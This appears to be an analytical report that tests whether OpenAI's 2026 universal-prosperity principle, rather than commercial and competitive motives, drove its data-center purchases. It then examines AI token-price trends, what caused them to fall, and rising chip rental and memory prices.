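### Does the reading cover the recapitalization?

The Decoder, heise online, TechRadar, Harvey and Desmarais don't mention the recapitalization. Keegan comes closest, describing Altman as "fresh off a revised agreement with Microsoft", but that phrase comments only on timing, and it concerns Microsoft's contract, not the removal of the profit caps. OpenAI also announced the revision a day after the principles, although Altman would have known about the negotiations.

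Critics of the recapitalization have based their case on other documents. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, starts from the Charter's promise of a fiduciary duty to humanity. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) measures the company against the law and its agreement with California. It argues that OpenAI was never likely to put its mission ahead of profit, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Two months before the principles came out, the Fletcher School (2026) described the main goal of the restructuring as attracting more private investment "in the race for AI dominance".

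Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a center for responsible AI at New York University, went further after the funding round of late 2024, when OpenAI was still planning the change. In NYU Tandon's *Why OpenAI is becoming a for-profit business*, she said the change showed that OpenAI had never really treated everybody's well-being as a central priority. The change alone can't show that, because a company that sincerely wanted to serve everyone might still need more money than donors or capped investors would provide.

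One could argue that the principle also covers the recapitalization, though the argument has a gap. OpenAI needed investors with uncapped returns to pay for its data centers, so defending the data centers indirectly defends the way it raised the money, and Altman's "and much more" is broad enough to include the recapitalization. But wanting everyone to have cheap AI is a reason to raise a lot of money, and not obviously a reason to remove every limit on what investors can earn. OpenAI defended that step separately, by pointing to the resources it would give the Foundation.

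### Three different accusations

Someone who calls the principle a justification could be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that Altman is defending past decisions, that he found the reason after making them, or that he believes the reason but bought the computing power for a different one.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
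| Altman uses the principle to defend past decisions | He links existing practices to a purpose | He discusses only future decisions |
| He found the reason after the decisions | No sign of it before the contracts; drafts in which staff search for a rationale | The same reason in print before the contracts |
| He believes it, but it did not drive the decisions | Internal papers that rely on revenue or competition; similar purchases by companies without the belief | Choices that cost OpenAI money and widened access |

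Altman is openly defending past decisions. He writes that things OpenAI already does "are driven by" its belief in universal prosperity. There is nothing damning about this, since people who make unusual decisions ought to explain them.

An after-the-fact justification is worse. It is a reason someone offers for a decision they made earlier on other grounds. It isn't necessarily a lie, because a chief executive can sincerely come to believe that what is good for the company is good for the world. That belief may be strongest when the company most needs it.

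Altman's sincerity is hard to judge from his prose. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that many of his statements resemble "hustles" or "pitches", but allowed that he might believe them. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* made a similar point more kindly about his June 2025 essay, which it considered both serious and meant to persuade.

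The principle is weak evidence of what Altman believes, because OpenAI had good reasons to publish it whether or not he believed it. Suppose the probability that OpenAI would publish such a statement is 90% if he believes it and 80% if he doesn't. Someone who starts out undecided, at 50%, should move to only about 53% after reading it (0.45 divided by 0.85). These probabilities are invented, but the result will be similar whenever they are close together. Statements from before OpenAI had anything to defend are stronger evidence, and so are private documents.

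### What OpenAI said before and during the purchases

Altman had the idea behind the principle before April 2026, so he did not invent it then to justify decisions already taken, though he may still have used it that way. In September 2024, four months before OpenAI announced Stargate, he argued that wide access to AI required cheap and abundant compute. He again linked low cost to wide benefits in February and June 2025, before the large contracts of that autumn.

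The record gives less support to his claim that this belief *drove* the purchases. When OpenAI launched Stargate, it cited American leadership, jobs and national security, but not cheaper AI. The omission is weak evidence, because the companies announced the project the day after a new president took office, when national security was a natural thing to stress. Still, if universal prosperity was the fundamental reason, it is odd that OpenAI left lower costs out of the announcement of its largest project.

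By September 2025, Altman was giving several reasons at once. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) cited the scarcity of compute and its importance for revenue, and wrote that access to AI might eventually become a fundamental human right. He also wanted the United States to catch up with countries that were building chip factories and power plants much faster. The essay includes the belief behind the principle alongside patriotic and financial reasons, and Altman didn't rank them.

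Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that Brockman's insistence on thinking big was essential to the AMD deal. Brockman testified on May 5, 2026, nine days after the principles appeared, that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, compared with roughly $30 million in 2017. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) attributed the increase to more advanced models and a wider audience. Serving a wider audience fits the principle quite well. But training more advanced models also takes a lot of compute, and it first makes OpenAI more competitive and gives people cheaper AI only later, if at all.

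What was new in April 2026, then, was the claim that this belief caused the purchases.

### The week of publication

OpenAI had much to explain the week Altman published his post. Three days earlier, it had charged higher prices for its new model, GPT-5.5. The trial of Musk's lawsuit was about to begin, and the Microsoft revision came a day after the post. On April 28, a report that OpenAI had missed some internal targets weighed on technology stocks, according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*. By June, the company had filed for a stock market listing. The Decoder wrote that the principles were probably also an indirect response to criticism of OpenAI's February deal with the Pentagon, which had led some users to boycott ChatGPT.

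The listing is the most plausible of these influences. OpenAI spends far more than it earns and will have to explain why to future shareholders, and "a future of universal prosperity" is a better explanation than the fear of falling behind Google. The trial also gave OpenAI a reason to talk about its mission, because Musk accused its leaders of abandoning it. The price rise is a less plausible influence, since Altman promises cheaper infrastructure but doesn't say what OpenAI will charge.

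But OpenAI is in the news so often that a post on almost any date would have appeared close to some embarrassing news. Even if Altman chose the date deliberately, the timing could explain only why he *published* a justification that weekend. OpenAI had signed the contracts between two and nine months earlier, so the events of April can't explain why it signed them.

### Private notes and sworn testimony

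Musk's lawsuit revealed private emails and notes, which are better evidence of motive than anything OpenAI wrote for the public. Much of this material is old. One of the first trial exhibits that The Verge (2026) listed was a June 2015 exchange in which Altman described a five-part plan to Musk.

The most damaging passages come from Brockman's 2017 personal notes, which the judge quoted in January when she sent the case to trial. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman called that moment the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November 2017, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if three months later they were turning it into a b-corp, a company with a social purpose, "then it was a lie".

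These notes show that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while OpenAI considered its future structure, and that he knew its public and private positions might differ. They are a good reason not to take later statements of purpose on trust. But he was writing about ownership and Musk, eight years before the data center contracts, and his notes don't reveal what Altman wanted.

Altman's personal finances are, if anything, evidence against this reading. He holds no shares in OpenAI, as he discussed with Vanity Fair in October. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying that if the share price drops, "then it falls". Owning no shares removes the most direct financial motive, though a chief executive can want power, status or victory over competitors just as much as money. His promise to put the mission first was also easy to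 make while OpenAI had no public shareholders.

The testimony about compute is more useful. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how OpenAI's founders began discussing a for-profit company in 2017, after their AI beat a top player at the video game Dota 2. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told jurors that progress in AI requires "a big computer". Musk wrote to the others in 2018 that competing with Google "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI wanted expensive projects such as giant data centers, and Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google.

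OpenAI's founders wanted enormous computers years before Altman presented them as a way to make AI cheap for everyone. They wanted to build more powerful AI, and to do so before or alongside Google. They may have hoped that such AI would eventually benefit everyone, as OpenAI promised in its Charter. O'Brien concluded that it remains disputed how much profit mattered in OpenAI's change of structure, but that the cost of AI clearly limited the company's options.

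None of this evidence comes from the negotiations with Oracle, AMD or Amazon. Board papers or financial models from 2025 would be much stronger evidence, particularly if they included an estimate of how much OpenAI's orders would reduce the cost of compute. A company that bought data centers mainly to make AI cheaper would presumably have tried to calculate this.

In one case, outsiders can compare how OpenAI said it would use its computing power with what it did. It had promised 20% of that power to a team studying how to keep superintelligent AI safe. Harvey, summarizing an investigation by The New Yorker, wrote that the team reportedly received far less and that OpenAI dissolved it before it finished its work. Safety research isn't the same as wide access, but the case shows that a sincere-sounding commitment did not determine how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

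### Would OpenAI have bought the compute anyway?

Ordinary business reasons can explain most of the purchases. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech whom O'Brien quoted, compared AI to the car industry: "People want your car, you need to build the factory ahead of demand." Altman had made a similar argument in November 2025. On this account the timing is normal, although the amounts are still remarkable.

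Competition is another reason. In the full version of her column, which ThePrint republished as *OpenAI has just the right person to curb its wild spending* (2026), Olson granted that Altman had a point in wanting more compute, because it would let him launch models quickly and stay ahead of Google and Anthropic. But she reported that the board was asking him tough questions about the data center deals. She also reported that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had warned that OpenAI might struggle to pay for future contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Olson compared the spending to the rush to lay fiber-optic cable in 1999, much of which went unused for more than a decade.

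Olson also thought Altman appeared to have left Friar out of some conversations about data center spending. Altman and Friar both called talk of discord "ridiculous". If Altman did leave her out, he was probably relying more on conviction than on careful financial planning, which counts slightly against the view that these were purely commercial decisions. But his conviction could have been that customers would come, rather than anything about prosperity.

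A comparison with other companies doesn't settle it either. Lévesque points out that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also claim to be building AI for the benefit of humanity, yet Anthropic's biggest deal in April 2026 was a commitment of $100 billion, while OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion. A general wish to benefit everyone therefore can't explain why OpenAI bought so much. Its decision to serve hundreds of millions of people for free might explain it, because that takes a lot of chips. But free users are also potential subscribers and an audience for advertisers, so a company interested only in money could have chosen the same strategy.

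More compute helped OpenAI serve more people, train better models and earn more revenue. As long as the same contracts serve all three aims, signing them can't show which aim mattered most to the company.

### How far the best defense goes

OpenAI's defenders can point out that Altman has argued for sharing the gains from AI since at least 2021, well before he had a data center program to defend. Companies also routinely explain their strategy by their mission, and often can't discuss a large contract until they have signed it, so an explanation given after a decision may still be the true one. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) repeats all five principles and describes them as shaping how it builds AI and takes part in public policy, so they are more than a defense of old contracts.

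That is a good answer to the charge that Altman invented the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief drove OpenAI's decisions, as he claims, because his aim has stayed the same while his methods have changed a great deal. In 2021 he wanted to tax large companies, including OpenAI if it grew big enough, and pay the money to citizens. From 2024 he put more weight on spreading AI itself, which requires the computing power that OpenAI buys and sells. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as ChatGPT's unexpected popularity, but the newer method suits his company much better than the tax did.

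OpenAI has also used the same aim to defend opposite decisions. In 2019 it presented the cap on investors' profits as a step toward benefiting everyone, and in 2025 it said much the same about removing the cap. The aim fits both decisions, so it can't explain why OpenAI chose one over the other. The difference between 2019 and 2025 was how much money OpenAI needed.

The most defensible reading is that Altman believes in universal prosperity and that the purchases are compatible with that belief. Saying they were "driven by" it is a much stronger claim, and he hasn't shown that OpenAI would have bought less compute without it.

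Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that it suits technology executives when the public debates their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. She has a point, since a data center costs the same whatever its owner believes. But OpenAI's motives still matter for predicting what it will do when wide access and revenue conflict. For instance, if its costs fall, it can either lower its prices or keep the difference.

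## What happened to the price of AI after April 2026, and why

In the seven months after Altman published the universal prosperity principle, OpenAI raised the token price of its best model but cut the price of its small model, Luna, by about 90% between July and late September. Whether AI got cheaper therefore depends on what a customer wants from it. The price of any given level of ability fell quickly, more because of better software and competition than because of new data centers.

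### OpenAI's list prices

The table gives prices for standard service, in dollars per million tokens. Most come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dated record of changes for developers. The July 9 prices are calculated from the percentage cuts OpenAI made later, and the price of GPT-6.1 Terra is calculated from the half-price rate for slower service.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
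| March 5 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra, after a 20% cut | $2 | $12 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after an 80% cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary discount | $4 | $20 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
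| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

The November prices are from OpenAI's online price list on November 21. GPT-6 Astra still cost $10 and $50, and OpenAI planned to end the discount on GPT-5.6 Sol on November 30.

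OpenAI's best model cost four times as much per input token in September as in March. Even after the cheaper GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the price was 3.2 times the March level for input and 2.7 times for output. The fall in Sol's price from $5 to $2 partly reflects its lower position in OpenAI's range, since it was the strongest model in July but Astra took that place in September.

The range of OpenAI's prices became much wider. In July, a token from the best model cost five times as much as one from the cheapest GPT-5.6 model. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 80 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna. An average price would not show this difference, and would depend mostly on how many people used each model.

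Few large customers pay exactly the list price. Developers who can wait pay half the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra, and those who want the fastest service pay six times the standard rate, so a million input tokens can cost from $5 to $60. Requests with more than 272,000 input tokens also cost twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output, according to OpenAI's technical documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*.

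The largest discount is for cached input, meaning text that the model has already processed in an earlier request. It matters most for agents, which reread the same files and instructions at every step. A million cached tokens cost $1 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose an agent reads a million cached tokens and 50,000 new ones, and writes 20,000. Excluding the fee for storing text in the cache, the job costs $2.50 with GPT-6 Astra ($1 + $0.50 + $1) and $1.60 with GPT-6.2 Astra ($0.40 + $0.40 + $0.80). That is a saving of 36%, although the prices of new input and output fell by only 20%.

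### The GPT-5.5 price increase

Three days before the principle appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the token price of GPT-5.4, which stayed on sale at its old price, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that the new model would need fewer tokens for comparable tasks. If so, those tasks would cost customers less than twice as much as before.

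Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 cost about 20% more than GPT-5.4 to run on its benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). If the price per token doubles and the total cost rises by only 20%, the model must have used about 40% fewer tokens, weighted by price (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6).

OpenRouter found a much larger cost increase in its customers' actual use. It calculated the average cost per million tokens for requests of different lengths, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reported.

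| Input tokens in the request | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | $4.89 | $9.37 | 92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | $2.25 | $3.81 | 69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | $1.42 | $2.15 | 51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | $1.02 | $1.65 | 62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | $0.74 | $1.10 | 49% |
| Over 128,000 | $0.71 | $1.31 | 85% |

One reason for the difference is that a model can save tokens only on what it writes, while the customer decides how much it has to read. A hard math question with 10,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $0.325 with GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.5 writes 40% less, the same question costs $0.41, or 26% more. Summarizing a long report, with 100,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, costs $0.28 with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.5 it costs about $0.54, or 91% more, even if the model again writes 40% less. When a new model writes less than the one it replaces, tests with short questions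 and long reasoning will therefore show a smaller cost increase than work with long documents will.

GPT-5.5's responses were 19% to 34% shorter than before for requests above 10,000 tokens. For the shortest requests, they were about as long as before, perhaps because simple questions require little reasoning that could be cut.

The two companies also measured different things. Artificial Analysis compared the cost of running the same tests, while OpenRouter divided spending by tokens. A model that finishes a job in three steps instead of five saves the customer money, but the cost per million tokens doesn't reflect that saving. OpenRouter's figures may therefore exaggerate the increase for people who run agents. They also cover only April, when developers had access to GPT-5.5 for just the last week. Those who switched immediately may have given it different work.

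In OpenRouter's data, responses to requests of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens became 52% longer. Because output costs six times as much as input, this should have raised the average price by more than 100%, but it rose by only 69%. Something else must have changed, most likely the share of cached text. The averages for long requests are also well below GPT-5.4's $2.50 input price, which suggests that much of the text was cached.

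The 20% figure also has a weakness, because the April comparison used an older method. Artificial Analysis (2026) did not include cached input in its cost estimates until June.

GPT-5.5 cost more to use by any of these measures, but it was also a better model. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 82.7% on coding tasks, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4. The gain was smaller on a test of professional work in 44 occupations, where the score rose from 83.0% to 84.9%, so switching would have helped many office users only a little.

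The price of that level of ability soon fell. In July, eleven weeks later, GPT-5.6 Terra matched GPT-5.5's score of 55 on Artificial Analysis' combined index, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI sold it for half the price per token. In its article on OpenRouter's study, The Decoder had predicted that prices would probably keep rising as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public, but this proved correct only for the flagship model.

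### The price of a fixed capability

Comparing Terra with GPT-5.5 is one example of using a more general measure, the lowest price at which any model reaches a given test score. Because this measure holds quality constant, a drop in it is closer to what economists mean by a fall in price than a drop in any single model's list price.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, estimated that this price has fallen 13-fold a year. The group looked for the cheapest way of reaching various scores on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill such as chess (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). The detailed data in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) start in 2023. On average, the price fell by 47% each quarter, which leaves about 8% of the starting price after four quarters (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08), a 13-fold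 drop.

The price of math fell fastest, by 16- to 19-fold a year, compared with 7- to 10-fold for the games. How long models have had an ability matters even more. When a model first reaches a given score, the price of reaching it falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

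Their best-known example shows a much steeper price drop than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched that score for $0.0004 a question. That 725-fold drop amounts to roughly 80-fold a year, about six times the rate Epoch AI found overall.

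TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the 13-fold estimate does not measure the fall in average prices. Customers benefit fully only if they switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears, and many want the best model instead. Developers can also train small models on questions like those in a benchmark, so a cheap model may match an expensive one's score without doing other work as well. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy but their numbers "reasonably representative of reality".

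Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to usefulness, even for the best models. In November, Epoch AI tried six of the best models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*, 2026). A company that has to check and correct the results will see its total cost fall more slowly than the price of tokens.

Nils Lehr, a reader of the September article, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in price could come from this subsidy rather than better technology. Lehr expected the decline to look much flatter if Epoch AI added those losses to the price. That would be true if losses per unit of computing had grown, but a constant subsidy would lower the price without much changing how fast it fell.

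Two OpenAI models from the autumn show how fast the early decline can be. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra cost $6.24 per task at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so Sol cost about $0.94. Sol's token price was 20% of Astra's, so the rest of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or a larger share of discounted ones.

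OpenAI had released Astra less than three months earlier. To offer the same score for a sixth of the cost so soon, it must have either improved its technology very quickly or charged early customers a high premium. It probably did some of both, but the two prices alone don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

People who want the best result available at any given time have seen their costs rise. Artificial Analysis reported in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) that Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. A customer who upgraded from OpenAI's previous model would probably have paid more, while one who switched from Anthropic's best model would have paid less.

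### Separating the causes

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined two sets of data in *The Price of Progress* to find out why prices fell. They took the cheapest provider's token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, and the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark from Epoch AI's records. Multiplying token price by tokens used gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, including the long reasoning that newer models often do. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025.

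They then fitted an equation of this form to the data for each benchmark:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × (model's score) + c × (time in years)

They transformed the score, because going from 95% to 97% is harder than going from 50% to 52%. The term for the score accounts for better models costing more, so *c* measures how the cost of a given score changes over time. If *c* is −1.67, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

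The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a careful buyer would ignore the others. Among these models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition math problems. It fell 4.7-fold a year on a test of software repair, but that estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32 includes values below 1, which would mean the cost rose.

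Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices were falling much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than the model costs to run. The researchers therefore treated the price trend for open models as the result of better technology alone, and any faster fall among closed models as an effect of competition. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they assumed that the hardware cost of the same performance falls 30% a year, and they attributed the rest of the open-model trend to algorithmic efficiency.

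The factors multiply, so calculating each cause's share of the total requires logarithms. The table shows those shares, based on the paper's results and the trend for all models rather than the one for closed models alone.

| Cause | Science questions, yearly factor | Share | Math problems, yearly factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 | 70% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 21% | 1.4 | 15% |
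| Competition and other pricing effects | 1.2 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |
| All causes | 5.3 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% |

If hardware had not improved at all, the cost of answering the science questions would still have fallen about 3.7-fold a year. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI gets cheaper mainly because of huge chip purchases. The purchases don't account for all of the savings from better hardware either, because chip designers would have made some progress even with smaller orders.

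The hardware estimate is questionable, but correcting it makes little difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite a source titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", but a 30% rise in performance per dollar reduces the cost of the same performance by 23%, not 30%. Using 23% would raise the algorithmic factor for science questions from 3.2 to about 3.5. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of the AI chips people bought rose by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, which gives a factor of about 3.1.

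These estimates count only arithmetic operations, but running a model also depends on how quickly chips move data. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. New chips seem to be better at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. If so, the table attributes to software some gains that came from better hardware.

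The residual also includes more than algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues count better training data and new model designs as algorithmic progress, along with anything they failed to measure. If companies that sell open models also cut their profit margins in those years, the lower prices are counted as software progress in the table. The results also depend on which models are included. Among all open models, rather than only those with the best combination of score and price, the cost of answering the science questions fell just 1.2-fold a year. After the adjustment for hardware, the algorithmic efficiency of this larger group appears to have got slightly worse, although the uncertainty is large.

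Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the best science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI similarly found that prices drop fastest for new abilities. Gundlach's team also found that the price of middling closed models fell suddenly, without a matching drop for open models, and attributed the sudden fall to competition.

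The study's data ends in November 2025, when OpenAI had signed most of its large contracts but had received little of the computing power. It shows that falling prices up to then were not a sign that the buildout was lowering costs, but the buildout could still lower them later.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of getting the best score available at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the top models were larger and reasoned for longer. They warned that if this continues, access to the best AI may become concentrated among people and organizations with big budgets. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per test.

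### Why OpenAI cut prices in July

In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI attributed one set of price cuts to models that take a more direct route through a task, software that generates tokens more efficiently, and better ways of keeping its hardware busy. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

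All the specific savings in that account come from software. OpenAI also wrote that abundant AI takes "both more compute and more productive compute", but it did not credit any saving to larger orders or new data centers. OpenAI wanted to defend its construction program, so it had good reason to mention any such saving.

The 20% saving also doesn't account for the size of the cuts. It applied to Sol, whose price OpenAI left unchanged that day, while OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Suppose Luna also became 20% cheaper to serve, and the new output price of $1.20 per million tokens still covered the cost. Then the old cost was at most $1.50 (0.8 × $1.50 = $1.20), and at least three quarters of the old $6 price would have been margin. If the margin was much smaller, either Luna's costs fell far more than Sol's or OpenAI began selling it at a loss. OpenAI wrote that the lower prices reflected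 "years of improvements", but it already knew about most of those when it set the original price three weeks earlier.

A change in the market is a better explanation for the timing. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* noted that price cuts often come months after a model's release, and suggested that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify what they charge. Martindale's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026) also linked crashing token prices and competitive models to the pressure to cut costs.

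The Chinese company DeepSeek had an especially cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. It had an intelligence score of 50 and cost roughly $0.028 per task, according to a chart from Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduced. Several other Chinese models that scored no higher cost ten times as much.

Luna scored 51 at its launch and cost about 80% less per task than Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Sol cost $1.04, so Luna cost about $0.21, which was already less than several of its Chinese competitors. If Luna used as many tokens as before, the July cut would have brought this down to about $0.04, close to the cheapest. The number in the DeepSeek model's name suggests that it was released on July 31, a day after OpenAI's announcement. If so, OpenAI can't have been reacting to that release, though it could easily have expected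 something like it.

The argument for universal prosperity depends on companies passing on their savings, and competition can force them to. But a competitor can push prices down even if it hasn't spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Chinese companies have helped do so despite a much weaker position in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in November that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

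### Does better software depend on more compute?

Defenders of the buildout can reply that finding more efficient algorithms also takes compute. Researchers develop better methods by training and testing many models, and each experiment uses chips that could be serving customers. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI's capabilities in recent years, but that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

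Kaplan was writing about what models can do rather than what they cost, but the two are related because a method that gets more ability from the same compute can usually get the same ability from less. His evidence also suggests that the size of training runs matters less than many outsiders thought. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates had typically been too high. This weakens the case for ever larger training runs, but provides little information about how many smaller experiments came first.

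Developers can also use training compute to make inference cheaper directly. They can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation, or train a small model on much more data than would make sense if training were the only expense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training. It warns that raw price declines include these savings, along with cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge.

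Spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run saves money only if people use the model enough. Suppose a developer can train one model for $10 million that costs $1 per million tokens to run, or another for $100 million that costs $0.10. The second saves $0.90 per million tokens, so it has to produce 100 trillion tokens to recover the extra $90 million. If it needed 100 times the training compute of the first, and so cost $1 billion, it would have to produce 1,100 trillion. A company with hundreds of millions of users can reach such totals, but a small one probably can't. OpenAI's size therefore helps make cheap AI possible, which is probably a better argument for the buildout than any Altman offers in the principle.

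This argument has two limits. First, OpenAI has not published how much of its computing power goes to efficiency research, and much of the buildout is for serving customers, which does not improve the software. Second, good methods spread, because researchers publish, engineers change jobs, and competitors can train on a rival model's output. If DeepSeek learned from larger American models, its low prices still depended on another company's expensive training run, but they did not require every large company to pay for its own.

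The trends also don't show how much compute the progress needed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year, about as fast as Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic efficiency has grown. The match may be a coincidence. With half the chips, efficiency might have improved nearly as fast or it might have stalled, and nobody has tested this.

### Chip rents and memory prices

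Altman's claim in the principle was about infrastructure, and by that measure AI became more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about AI chip rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected the H100 to get cheaper as newer chips replaced it.

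If a chip produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $0.47 when the chip costs $1.70 an hour and $0.65 when it costs $2.35. Engineers would have to get 38% more tokens out of each chip to return to the old cost. The 15% gain in token generation that OpenAI reported in July would cover less than half of that.

Chips were also hard to find at any price. SemiAnalysis wrote that short-term capacity was sold out for every type of chip, and that customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them. SemiAnalysis sells pricing data and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has an interest in the subject, but other sources agree about the direction.

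The sources agree much less about the level of prices. Tunguz (2026), an investor, cited an index in which Nvidia's newer B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Digital Citizen put the B200 at just under $5 as early as January and at $5.50 to $5.80 later. Prices vary with the provider and the length of the rental, so both sources could be right, but the doubling in six weeks probably doesn't represent the whole market.

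*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. The median price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips from 2020 to 2023 it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the increase for the newest chips must come from more powerful models joining the group over time. The rise for the H100 is better evidence of a shortage, because the chip itself did not change.

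Memory prices rose even faster. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of DRAM, the chips that hold data while a computer works on it, would reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. As a result, some data center operators delayed or abandoned projects, which worsened the shortage of chips to rent. Phones and laptops also use DRAM, so people who never use AI may have paid more for their devices too.

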